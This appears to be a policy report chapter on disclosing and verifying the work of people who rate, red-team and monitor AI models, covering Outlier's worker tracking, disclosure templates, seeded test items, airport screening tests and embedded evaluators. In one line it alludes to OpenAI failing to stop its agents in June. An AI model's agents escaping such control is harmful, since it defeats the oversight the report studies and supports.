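A client that pays for expert ratings has good reason to check who produces them, though the checks can harm honest workers. Someone could pass a vendor's entrance test and then hand the account to a cheaper worker. Workers could also paste in a chatbot's answers, as Xu and Malkin suspected most of their Mechanical Turk group of doing.

On 27 October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints about Outlier, a platform that Scale AI runs. According to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, Outlier has more than 900,000 freelancers, and Scale's customers include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Rijo (2026) reports in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* that noyb accuses Outlier of tracking workers with advertising and analytics tools, making them repeat biometric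 identity checks, and not answering their requests for their own data. Each complaint concerns one worker. noyb sent two to the Austrian regulator and one each to the French, Italian and Dutch regulators.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, the complaints describe up to 19 trackers, some of which record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a Paris-based research group, found that the recording could be turned into a video replay of a whole work session. Workers also have to send identity documents and a video of their face to the verification firm Persona.

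A face check can show a client that the account holder was present during the check, but not that the person knows any chemistry or stayed at the keyboard afterwards. A keystroke record can reveal pasted text, but it would be less useful against someone who reads a chatbot's answer on a phone and types it out. Of these measures, the advertising trackers are the hardest to justify as quality control, because sending data to TikTok, LinkedIn or Facebook does nothing to prove who rated an answer.

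The trackers could also be a risk for the client. Meta, which owns Facebook, bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025 and competes with several of Scale's other customers. Lisa Steinfeld Leiser, a lawyer at noyb, asked, "Why should LinkedIn or Facebook know which tasks you're working on?" If the trackers do reveal a worker's tasks, OpenAI and Google might share that concern.

Scale told journalists that the allegations were unfounded and inaccurate, and that it discloses its practices to contributors, who have to consent. No regulator had ruled on the complaints when Rijo reported them, and *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) also found in early November that regulators had not established any wrongdoing. Much of the dispute may depend on whether workers could refuse without losing the job, because EU data protection law requires consent to be freely given.

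If Scale is right, Outlier's privacy policy had already disclosed all this, at least in outline. But a worker would not learn from a policy that permits "analytics" that someone could replay the whole session as a video. Clients could learn more by asking Scale which checks it runs, how long it keeps the recordings, and how often the checks catch someone who should not be doing the work. If the checks hardly ever caught anyone, the intrusion would be difficult to defend even as a safeguard for the client. But a low catch rate would also be hard to interpret, since the checks might deter cheating or might be easy to evade.

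### An expert's experience, and sudden dismissals

The same platform recruits people for work that looks much better paid. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a man in Brighton who noticed an Outlier advert shortly before starting a PhD in literature. *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, an essay published in early 2026 by circe, a research engineer who trains language models, gives a fuller account. Her friend, whom she calls R, was studying mathematics and philosophy at a British university when he found Outlier while looking for tutoring work.

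R wrote maths problems with a single final answer and gave each problem and its answer to a model, which tried to work out the reasoning between them. If the reasoning went wrong, R marked the first faulty line and corrected it. The model then tried again from that point, usually needing up to three or four corrections before it got everything right. circe says this kind of data is critical to teaching models to reason.

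Outlier advertised $50 an hour, but about half of R's tasks were reviews of other people's problems, which paid $25. If he split his time equally between writing and reviewing, he would average $37.50. Outlier also paid nothing for a problem that the model solved too quickly. If he spent a fifth of his writing time on such problems, his average would fall to $32.50, before counting two hours of unpaid induction. That is still more than double the median wage of the American raters that TechEquity and AWU-CWA surveyed.

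The lower rate for reviewing could affect quality. Outlier relied on other mathematicians to catch mistakes and approve every problem and answer, yet it paid them half as much per hour as the people whose work they checked. Sama had paid its quality checkers more than its ordinary labellers. circe does not report how many errors got through, so it is impossible to tell whether Outlier's reviewers were careless or were underpaid for careful work.

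Outlier told R that it had deactivated his account for a violation it could not describe. He had no way to appeal, so he could not find out which rule he had broken, if any, or tell Outlier if its software had mistaken honest work for cheating. Workers could not talk to one another on the platform, and R said that he got only automated replies to his messages. This is one person's experience, told by a friend, and circe includes no response from Scale. Outlier could have disclosed part of what R experienced by stating the lower reviewing rate and the rule on unpaid problems in its advert.

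circe also describes larger cuts. She writes that Elon Musk's company xAI dismissed 500 generalist data annotators on a Friday night in September 2025, and that Mercor dismissed thousands of generalist contractors on $21 an hour before offering to take them back at $16. She gives no reply from either company and does not examine the effect on their work.

Such cuts could matter for safety even if every dismissed worker was easy to replace. New raters may apply the same guidelines more leniently or more strictly, which can change a model's scores even if its behaviour stays the same. A company might also improve the quality of its ratings by replacing generalists with specialists. xAI could help readers judge the effect by reporting in its model documentation how many raters it used for each version and how closely the old and new groups agreed on the same answers.

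### Why cases cannot show how common a problem is

Suppose vendors run 1,000 labelling projects and journalists uncover serious mistreatment in two of them. The public can't tell from those two stories how common such mistreatment is. It occurs in about 20 projects, or 2%, if journalists find one in ten cases, but in about 200, or 20%, if they find only one in 100.

The chance of exposure also varies greatly between vendors. Sama's workers shared an office, where they could compare payslips and organise. Its clients were famous, and after TIME's first article some reporters and lawyers already knew the company. Foxglove, a British non-profit, supported all three Kenyan lawsuits. A rater who works alone at home for an unnamed client and cannot contact other raters is much less likely to become part of a case. The number of cases about Sama is therefore a poor guide to whether it was worse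 than its competitors.

Cases are also more likely to concern pay and dismissal than the accuracy of the work. An unpaid worker is owed money and may have documents to prove it. A worker whose manager told her to rush has less reason to sue over the resulting bad ratings, and the users affected by them will probably never know.

Only five people, about one in 180,000 of Outlier's workers, are involved in noyb's complaints, but some practices are easier to generalise from than others. If the trackers are part of the website's standard code, they probably run for most people who use it, and a technical inspection of a few accounts could establish that. R's deactivation is harder to generalise from because Outlier decides on each account separately. Only Scale knows how many people it has removed, how many asked for a reason, and how many removals were mistakes.

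## What should be disclosed, and the objections

The public learned what Sama's workers earned because a journalist obtained their payslips. Several groups have drafted forms for disclosing such facts routinely, though none was written with incident responders in mind.

### The main proposals

The broadest proposal is Partnership on AI's *Transparency Template*, a draft for public comment from a non-profit that works with AI companies. It has five questions for each project team and eight for the whole company. Teams would explain how they set pay, whether it covers time spent reading instructions and finding tasks, and how workers can contest rejected work. The company would state where its workers live, what share of them come through vendors and platforms, and what support they get with traumatic material.

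Partnership on AI counts red-teaming and content moderation as data work, so its 13 questions also apply to red-teamers and some reviewers. But most of the questions concern fair treatment. A company could answer all of them without revealing how many items a worker handles in a day or how often workers are right.

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru and colleagues, 2021), one of two older schemes for documenting datasets, includes a question about who collected the data and how much they earned. In answer, *BEDD* (2023), a dataset for training game-playing agents, lists 20 contractors at $20 an hour and 65 crowdworkers at about $15. *Learning Action and Reasoning-Centric Image Editing from Videos and Simulations* (2024) lists seven crowdworkers at 22 cents per example. Its answer doesn't include the time each example takes, so the hourly rate could be $13.20 at one minute per example or $4.40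 at three.

*CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) has 25 questions for people who build datasets with crowdworkers. The questions cover the exact instructions, whose perspectives the builders sought or screened out, and how the builders turned conflicting answers into a single label. In a hypothetical case about abusive tweets, the builders recruit people who have experienced online harassment and leave the definition of "toxic" somewhat open. Either choice could change what a filter trained on the tweets blocks.

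*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) lists questions to answer before, during and after a red-teaming exercise. The questions cover the team's expertise, incentives, blind spots, time limit and instructions, and who is responsible for fixing the problems the team finds. A company that withholds details has to justify doing so.

A study of six red-teaming exercises found no standard for reporting them. Companies usually disclosed the cost of crowdworkers but not of experts. Some testers who had little time kept attacking the same area because it was easy. A reader who knew about the time limit could have suspected that harder areas went untested.

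The more recent *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. Under the standard, a company that uses human graders should report their number, qualifications, affiliations, recruitment and any training, how closely they agreed, and whether they graded without knowing who or what had written each answer. McCaslin and colleagues designed the standard for fixed sets of questions and warn that it isn't sufficient for red-teaming.

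In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose that evaluators of any kind report their expertise, track record, pay, time and access, and how the company selected them. They checked 20 evaluation reports published between 2023 and 2025. Twelve described the evaluators' expertise, but only three gave their background and only three covered selection, conflicts of interest or contracts. Those three tended to describe the people whose scores were compared with the model's, rather than the evaluators.

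| | Partnership on AI | Datasheets | *CrowdWorkSheets* | Feffer and colleagues (2024) | McCaslin and colleagues | Staufer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Yes | Yes | Yes | Incentives and total cost | No | Yes |
| Skills or background | Yes | Type of worker | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Instructions | Whether teams test them | No | Full text | Yes | Summary | As part of the method |
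| Time for the work | Only whether it is paid | Dates | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agreement between workers | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Harm to workers | Support | No | Risks and warnings | No | No | No |
| Caseload or detection rate | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Groups left out | Incident responders | All but raters | All but raters | All but red-teamers | All but raters | Reviewers, incident responders |

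Companies had rarely adopted forms they had to fill in by hand, so Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built software that compiles a record of each test from public information. Across 635 benchmarks (standard tests of AI models), the median record was 10.7% complete. Such a tool can show what is missing, but it can't supply facts about workers that nobody has published.

### What happened to a similar rule for auditors

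Investors also rely on checks by people they never meet. In November 2024 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US public companies, adopted a rule requiring many accounting firms to publish figures in eight areas. According to TXCPA (2025), a Texas accountants' association, these included average weekly working hours, annual training hours, years of experience and staff retention.

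Firms would have reported most of the figures for individual audits as well as for the whole firm, so an investor could have seen whether an overworked team had audited a particular company. One area, restatement history, was more about results than staffing, since companies restate their accounts when they find errors in them.

The rule never took effect. It needed approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but the SEC's *Notice of Withdrawal of Proposed Rules* (2025) records that the PCAOB withdrew it on 11 February 2025, before the SEC had decided. WICPA's *PCAOB withdraws proposed rules on firm and engagement metrics* (2025) reports that the AICPA, the accountants' national body, called the withdrawal "the right one". The AICPA had warned that the rule could drive small and medium-sized firms out of auditing public companies.

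Ho (2026), in *PCAOB seeks public input on standard-setting priorities for the first time*, reported that the PCAOB had asked in June for comments on reviving the idea. The PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* now lists it as a research project. Staff plan to ask investors and company audit committees which figures, "if any", they would find useful.

No firm ever reported under the rule, so we can't tell from it whether publishing workloads improves audits. Two of its features would still suit AI companies. Every firm would have used the same definitions, and a companion rule reserved sensitive material, such as the largest firms' financial statements and prompt reports of serious cyber incidents, for the regulator. Thomson Reuters' *In a win for audit firms, PCAOB withdraws transparency rules* explains that investor advocates wanted the figures so they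 would have better information when voting on whether to ratify a company's auditor.

### A disclosure list

Each item listed below could change someone's decision. "Public" means published in the system card or on a page linked from it. "Auditor" means any independent body that can see confidential records.

| Workers | What to disclose | Decision it would inform | Who should receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
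| Raters | Number, and share of work from each vendor or platform | Whether to discount ratings from a source known for AI-written answers | Public |
| Raters | Qualifications and training in the subject they rated | Whether a hospital should have its own clinicians test the model | Public |
| Raters | Kappa, and how the company settled disagreements | Whether to treat a small rise in a safety score as real | Public |
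| Raters | Typical hourly pay by country, counting unpaid time | Whether to take the job, or to buy from the company | Public |
| Raters | Purpose of the work, and any disturbing content | Whether to accept a task | Workers, before they start |
| Red-teamers | Number of people, and how many hours each worked | How far to trust a clean result | Public |
| Red-teamers | Relevant experience | Whether to bring in other specialists | Public in groups; CVs to an auditor |
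| Red-teamers | Instructions | Whether to compare two models' results | Public summary; full text to an auditor |
| Red-teamers | Version tested, and days from final report to release | Whether to apply the results to the released model | Public |
| Red-teamers | Who they reported to, tests that managers stopped, and flaws left unfixed | Whether to demand the original findings | Public totals; details to an auditor |
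| Reviewers | Cases per shift and minutes per case | Whether a regulator should require more staff | Public yearly average; details to the regulator |
| Reviewers | Languages, and hours of cover in each | Whether to offer the service in a country | Languages public; hours to the regulator |
| Reviewers | Exact threshold for telling the police | Whether lawmakers should set a different one | Public |
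| Reviewers | Detection and false-alarm rates | How much weight to give "no misuse found" | Rounded figures public; details to the regulator |
| Reviewers | Traffic that nobody reviews | Whether a business customer needs its own monitoring | That customer and the regulator |
| Incident responders | Number on call, and alerts per shift | Whether to accept the company's promised response time | Regulator |
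| Incident responders | Who can stop a run without a manager's approval | Whether the company's board should change the rule | Public |
| Incident responders | Time from first warning to containment, including warnings that staff dismissed | Whether to keep relying on the company's monitoring | Public, after each incident |
| Incident responders | Frequency and results of drills | Whether the company is ready to run a more capable model | Regulator |

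Some items need more than a label. "Expert" is a weak description of a red-teamer because, as *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out, nobody yet accredits or certifies AI evaluators, so the company has to describe what its experts have done. Feffer and colleagues found that instructions and set-ups varied in 13 ways, so a one-line summary of instructions can also leave out a lot.

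### An invented example

In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described its red-teaming as "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing". Its GPT-4 card was a little more informative. As Gillespie and colleagues note, it said OpenAI chose areas to test by "starting with an initial hypothesis of which areas may be the highest risk". The passage below shows what a company could write instead. The company, model and figures are invented.

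> This example is invented. Fourteen people tested whether Model X gives dangerous advice to users with eating disorders. Six were clinicians who treat these disorders, five had recovered from one, and three were employees experienced in jailbreaking. They worked a total of 420 hours over two weeks, ranging from 12 to 55 hours each. Everyone had three hours of paid training and earned $70 an hour whether or not their attacks worked. They tested a near-final version in English, with all safeguards on, and sent their final report to the head of safety 19 days before release. No manager stopped or narrowed the test. In a trial on an older model with ten known flaws of this kind, the team found seven. In Model X, the team found nine flaws. We fixed seven of them, and the other two appear only in very long conversations. An outside auditor has the full instructions and the successful attacks.

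This takes about 150 words, and readers can act on it. A Spanish health service would know to run its own tests in Spanish. The trial on the older model also gives a rough detection rate of 70%. A reader who initially thought it 50% likely that Model X had some other flaw of this kind would lower that to about 23% if the team didn't report it.

Because the trial used only ten known flaws, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%, so the answer could lie between 6% and 39%. That range is wide, but readers couldn't calculate any range from OpenAI's phrase.

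### Trade secrets

Companies may object that disclosure would show rivals how they train their models. Anthropic now calls details of its data vendors proprietary, but its researchers published such details in 2022. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a core group of about 30 crowdworkers, roughly half from the freelance site Upwork and half from Mechanical Turk. In a typical week, the Mechanical Turk workers produced 80–85% of the core group's comparisons between answers. The researchers also said they talked to the group daily and tried to pay everyone well above California's minimum wage.

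That was before ChatGPT's release, and Anthropic has more to lose now. A detailed rating guide could help a competitor copy a model's behaviour, so it makes sense to show the full text only to an auditor. A competitor would probably gain little from knowing that raters had six hours of training or that their agreement had a kappa of 0.6. Researchers already disclose such details routinely. The NeurIPS conference, a leading venue for AI research, asks authors who used crowdworkers whether their paper includes the full instructions and details of pay, as the checklist in *HABIT* (2026) shows.

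### Security of staff and methods

This objection has more force. An attacker who knew the names of the people on call could try to bribe or deceive them. An attacker who knew that nobody read Estonian at night could write in Estonian then. Detection rates for each type of threat would show which ones reviewers usually miss.

None of the listed items requires publishing names, and the most sensitive figures would go only to a regulator. McCaslin and colleagues propose a way to withhold sensitive information without leaving the public uninformed. The company omits the dangerous detail from its report and gives it to an independent body, such as an AI security institute, which then adds a statement to the report. A company that does this loses no marks under their scoring system.

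Secrecy also has a drawback, because a company can easily leave a weakness unfixed when nobody else knows about it. The EU already requires Meta to publish how many moderators it has for each language, even though this reveals which languages have few. Delaying publication can reduce the security risk. OpenAI published its timeline of the Hugging Face break-in after the incident, when much of the information was no longer useful to an attacker.

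### Workers' privacy

*Android in the Wild* (2023), a paper about a dataset for controlling phones, says that its contractors earned a living wage but does not give even an estimated hourly rate, citing "global privacy concerns". Withholding the rate seems overcautious, because an average for a large group would not reveal any individual's income.

The privacy concern is more serious for small groups. If a company says that one of its three chemists used to work at a particular weapons laboratory, former colleagues may recognise her. Staufer and colleagues suggest anonymising or combining such information, for instance by giving the panel's total years of experience. But a combined figure would hide that the panel had two veterans and a novice, which could explain why its members disagreed. An auditor should therefore see the individual CVs.

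### Cost to small developers

Staufer and colleagues accept that detailed reporting could burden small organisations, a concern the AICPA also had about small accounting firms. However, a company that pays 14 testers already knows how many there are, how long they worked and what they earned. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their own criteria, and many took only a few sentences.

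Measuring performance takes more work. If each reviewer reads 50 test cases at eight minutes a case, each test takes about 67 working hours at a company with ten reviewers and about 13 at a company with two. Someone also has to write the cases. Regulators could give small developers longer to comply, as the PCAOB planned to give an extra year to firms that audited 100 or fewer companies. A start-up that builds on another company's model could link to that company's disclosure and report only on its own workers.

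### Box-ticking

A company can complete a disclosure form without revealing much. The image-editing researchers answered the datasheet's question about pay, yet readers still can't work out an hourly wage. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". A long disclosure could have the same effect if regulators treated a complete form as proof of good work.

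Precise questions help. McCaslin and colleagues asked about details such as the question-writers' experience in the field, rather than whether a report describes how a test was developed. They also had five people score two real reports using a late draft of their criteria, which they then clarified.

Companies can game even a precise figure. One that has to publish training hours, for example, could make its raters sit through longer videos. This is a reason to report results, such as detection rates, alongside hours, and to drop any item nobody uses. Workers could help choose the items, since they know which figures are easy to inflate. In *Improving Labor Transparency in AI through Worker Inclusion*, Partnership on AI gives the example of Sepsis Watch, a hospital tool that helps diagnose sepsis. Healthcare workers helped design its fact sheet, which resembles the warning label on a medicine.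 A better disclosure form still can't ensure that a company's figures are true.

### Automation

Models now do most of the initial review and much of the red-teaming, but many people still do this work, so disclosure about them still matters. In September 2026, Tech Times UK reported that upwards of 10,000 agency-managed contractors were involved in training OpenAI's models.

Human experts also set the standard for the models that replace them as graders. When a model grades answers, McCaslin and colleagues want the company to say whether it compared the grades with those of human experts, how many experts there were, and what qualifications they had. In their sample answer, three microbiologists regrade 192 of 1,920 answers. If all three shared a mistaken belief with the model, the comparison would miss the error, which would carry over to the other 1,728 answers. Automation therefore makes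 it more important to know who the experts are.

Most red-teaming practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) also trusted human judgement more than automated judgement, although using models to evaluate results had become standard. They had no agreed criteria for choosing the people.

Some items on the list will become obsolete. A company that used no human raters could say so and skip the items on rater pay and training. It would need to say which model did the rating, how it modified that model, and who checked the results.

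## How the quality of the work could be verified

In the invented passage about Model X, 14 people, including six clinicians, looked for dangerous advice about eating disorders. An outsider verifying this account would have to check whether the six people exist and are clinicians, whether the team worked the stated hours and followed the stated instructions, and whether people working this way find real problems. These need separate checks because genuine clinicians might have had one afternoon instead of two weeks, and a team can follow its instructions exactly and still miss most of the flaws.

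The company's claims also have to be precise enough to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) worries that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies, because they don't yet make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. She is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, but claims about safety workers present the same difficulty. An auditor can check a figure such as "420 hours" against the payroll, but can't refute a description such as "rigorous".

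### People, records and complaints

To check credentials, a verifier needs a complete list of the people who did the work. The list should come from payment records, because a vendor asked to write one could leave out people with doubtful credentials. The verifier then asks universities and licensing bodies to confirm the qualifications of everyone in a small group, such as 14 red-teamers, or of a random sample from a large one, such as 5,000 raters. If 100 randomly chosen raters all have the degrees they claimed, the share of raters with false credentials is probably below 4%.

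A genuine degree doesn't show that its holder did the work. Identity checks during a shift can help, though noyb's complaints about Outlier show how intrusive they can become. The verifier should also compare people's qualifications with their task logs to catch vendors that recruit biologists and then give them general work.

Staffing records can show whether a company's account of the process is possible. Suppose a company says its reviewers spend eight minutes on each case. Ten reviewers on eight-hour shifts have 4,800 minutes between them, enough for 600 cases. If the logs show that they closed 1,500 cases that day, they had at most 3.2 minutes for each, so the company's account is wrong. Comparing records from two organisations, such as the vendor's invoices and the AI company's timestamps, helps because one manager can't easily alter both. Such a comparison could have settled the dispute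 over workload at Sama, but it wouldn't have shown how accurate the labels were.

Some facts are never recorded. For example, one Chinese red-teamer reported that a boss hinted the defenders should win, and no log would show such a hint. To learn of these facts, a verifier has to interview randomly chosen workers in private, including people who have left. The company also has to release them from any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from answering.

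A fairly small number of interviews can be enough to reveal a problem. If one worker in ten has seen a manager interfere with a test, interviews with 20 randomly chosen workers have an 88% chance of including at least one who saw it. But if only half of those who saw it would tell a stranger, the chance of hearing about it falls to 64%. Interviews are therefore better for confirming that a problem exists than for ruling one out.

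Complaint channels have a similar weakness, because workers who make no complaints may be satisfied or may be afraid to complain. A verifier can learn more by checking whether vendors' staff can use the channel, how long replies take, and what changed as a result of complaints. The verifier could also submit a few test complaints, as CCDH did with OpenAI.

### Planting violations in the queue

Unlike these checks, seeded test items measure whether reviewers recognise danger. A tester from outside the review team collects conversations that clearly break the rules, and experts agree on the right verdict for each. The tester then slips them into the ordinary queue and counts how many the reviewers catch. The test should also include harmless conversations that look suspicious, to measure false alarms.

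Suppose a team catches 54 of 60 seeded violations. Its estimated detection rate is 90%, but it would probably have scored slightly differently on another 60. The usual formula for the margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share caught and n is the number of items. Here the margin is 7.6 percentage points, which gives a range of 82% to 98%. This formula is unreliable for small samples with a rate near 100%, so statisticians often use a corrected version called the Wilson interval. It runs from about 80% to 95%. The team may therefore miss as few as one violation in 20 or as many as one in five.

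Rearranging the formula gives the number of items needed for a smaller margin. A margin of 3 points either way requires 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.03², or about 385 items. Halving the margin takes four times as many items.

The interval accounts only for chance, not for flaws in the test. If 30 of the 60 seeded conversations came from brand-new accounts that reviewers had learned to recognise as tests, a team that caught all 30 of those and 24 of the others would score 90%. Its detection rate on the 30 convincing conversations would be 80%, with an interval of 63% to 90%. Conversations that are too easy to catch also inflate the score, even if nobody suspects a test.

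Real past violations don't look artificial, but using them in a test introduces another bias. A company mostly knows about the violations its reviewers caught, so the test would contain few of the kind they miss. The tester should add cases that were discovered in other ways, such as through a police inquiry or a user's complaint.

Rare kinds of violation need their own sample. If 2% of violations concern biological weapons, a random set of 60 would contain about one such case, with a 30% chance of containing none. A team that missed every bioweapons conversation could still score 98% or 100%. To test whether the team catches these conversations, the tester has to plant perhaps 30 bioweapons cases and report the result separately. Even if the team caught all 30, its true detection rate for such cases could be as low as 89%.

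The frequency of seeded items matters too, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. In experiments reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people searching for rare targets also looked at fewer objects in each image, decided sooner that nothing was there, and raised fewer false alarms. If half the queue were planted violations, reviewers would be more alert during the test than they usually are.

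A realistic frequency makes the test slow. If one conversation in 100 is a seeded violation, reviewers have to read 38,500 conversations to see 385 of them. Ten reviewers who each handle 60 cases a day would need 64 working days, or about three months. At one in ten, they would finish in just over a week, but the score would be a weaker measure of their ordinary work.

### Fictional threats at airports

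Airports have long used this method. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the scan of a real passenger's bag. Supervisors use the share of these images that each screener catches to identify who needs more training. At many airports, EU rules require a screener who falls below the minimum to retrain and pass a test before returning to the job.

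The inserted images also make threats less rare and give screeners regular feedback, both of which may improve their performance. The score therefore measures how well screeners do when they know that test images are common. An AI company that tested its reviewers for one month a year couldn't assume that they did as well in the other eleven months.

In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners at one European airport to rate how realistic 600 test images looked. Screeners at the airport caught 88% of inserted threats. After correcting for the mix of hits and misses in the sample, the researchers found that 34% of the images looked unrealistic. In some, the software had placed the threat badly, so that it seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, for example. Others showed a hiding place that no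 terrorist would choose, such as the top of a small purse. Images looked unrealistic in 65% of cases when the threat was among loose items in a tray, but in only 8% when it was inside a bag.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the unrealistic images could have inflated the score. If screeners caught all of them, they must have caught about 82% of the rest to reach 88% overall. They would then have missed about 18% of the convincing images, instead of 12%. Even these may be easier to spot than real threats, because screeners rarely see a real bomb and can't be sure what one looks like.

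Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the score probably overstates how many real threats screeners would catch. They still think it is useful for comparing screeners, because those who do better on inserted images also do better on a separate certification test. An AI company could likewise use seeded items to find reviewers who need help, though it shouldn't publish the score as the share of dangerous conversations it catches.

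A false alarm may do more harm at an AI company than at an airport. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* explains that a flagged bag usually goes to a second search, in which staff open it and test for traces of explosives. A false alarm by a reviewer at an AI company could send police to someone's home. A company that rewarded reviewers only for catching seeded violations would encourage false alarms.

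A good method can fail in practice, as it did at some US airports. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Congress's audit office, examined testing by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at nearly 440 airports. In 2013, almost 14% of airports sent headquarters no threat-image results. Some had switched the system off because it didn't work with new X-ray machines, and some older machines couldn't upload results automatically. TSA had no routine way to check whether every airport had reported. GAO recommended that staff send the results by hand where necessary.

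TSA also ran covert tests, in which people posing as passengers tried to carry prohibited items through checkpoints. Local TSA staff organised most of these tests. In 2015, TSA hired a contractor to repeat them at 40 airports. The contractor's results differed from the local ones at most of these airports, and TSA officials said that screeners had done worse in the contractor's tests. The local results had probably overstated how well screeners performed.

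TSA suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. Officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted struggled to find people the screeners wouldn't recognise to play passengers. One smaller airport used new hires, members of the National Guard and FBI staff. The gap narrowed after TSA discussed the contractor's findings with airport managers and extended the contractor's work by six months. The scores are classified, so the public can't tell how large the gap was.

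Better tests did not guarantee better airport screening. Covert tests by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general in 2017 still found deficiencies in screeners' performance, according to a later report in GAO's *Aviation Security* series. TSA had neither required airports to act on the recommendations from its own covert tests nor tracked whether they did. Anyone verifying the work of people who review AI systems should therefore return after a poor result to check what the company did about it.

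### Repeating the work

Seeded items test only for problems the tester already knows about. In a blind second review, another person reads the same real conversations without seeing the first reviewer's verdicts, because someone who had seen them might just agree.

Suppose two reviewers read the same batch, and an expert confirms the violations they report. The second reviewer finds 30, and the first found 24 of those. The first reviewer's detection rate is roughly 80%. The estimate is too high if both reviewers overlook the same things, perhaps because they had the same training. The second reviewer should therefore come from another team, and preferably another employer.

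The batch has to include conversations that the first reviewer or the automated filter passed as harmless, since any missed violations will be there. Random sampling works badly when violations are very rare. If a second reviewer reads 10,000 passed conversations and finds nothing, the true rate could still be almost four in 10,000. At that rate, ten million passed conversations would contain nearly 4,000 violations. The verifier can improve on this by taking extra samples where misses are more likely, such as from conversations in languages with few reviewers or conversations that the filter nearly flagged.

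A company can check red-teaming by having a second team repeat the exercise. The second team needs the same model version, instructions and amount of time, but it must not see the first team's findings. The company therefore has to keep a copy of the model from before it fixed any flaws.

The overlap between the two lists can be used to estimate how many flaws neither team found. The invented team found nine flaws in Model X. If a second team found eight, and six were on both lists, the standard estimate of the total is 9 × 8 / 6, or 12. The teams would have found 11 between them, so the estimate is that they missed one.

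This estimate is optimistic because some flaws are easier to find than others. Both teams will probably find the obvious ones, so their lists will overlap a lot even if many obscure flaws remain. But a small overlap is a clear warning. If the teams had only two flaws in common, the estimate would rise to 36, and neither list would be much use as a guide to the model's safety.

Repeating the exercise needn't be very expensive. If the second team also worked 420 hours at $70 an hour, its wages would come to $29,400. Time before a release may be harder to find, as SecureBio's tight schedule showed. The two teams could work at the same time, or the second could test the model after release, when its findings would still show how reliable the first team's methods were.

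### Who could do the checking

Most of these methods need confidential records or access to the company's systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. These "embedded evaluators" would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and would report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation.

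Anthropic has begun to do this voluntarily. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team such access, and it also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees now have workspace and equipment in Anthropic's offices.

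An embedded evaluator can watch decisions as people make them, which is a large change from METR's earlier reviews. For its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR relied partly on a version with five passages the public couldn't see, and on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says evaluators will also be able to speak directly to employees, which would make confidential interviews much easier.

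Evaluators have good reason to look at the people as well as the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether monitoring covers every use and how the company responds to worrying behaviour. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it is trying to become an embedded evaluator, but OpenAI's failure to stop its agents in June supports the argument.

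Employee-like access has an important gap, because most raters don't work in the AI company's offices. An evaluator working there could interview the researcher who reads flagged transcripts but might never meet anyone like Katya, who worked through Mercor. To reach such workers, the evaluator would also need rights under the vendor's contract.

The bigger dispute is about independence. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre where some of those employees also work. Gyges suggests that an accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

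These ties could matter especially when the evaluator has to judge people, because it is harder to report that a friend's team failed a test than that a model did. METR discloses its connections, which helps readers allow for them, but judging friends is still awkward.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has tried to set rules for such conflicts in AEF-1, its standard for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard overlooks recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. He also writes that it can't deal with evaluators who soften their findings so that the company will invite them back. A fixed term of access, which the company couldn't shorten after a critical report, would reduce that pressure.

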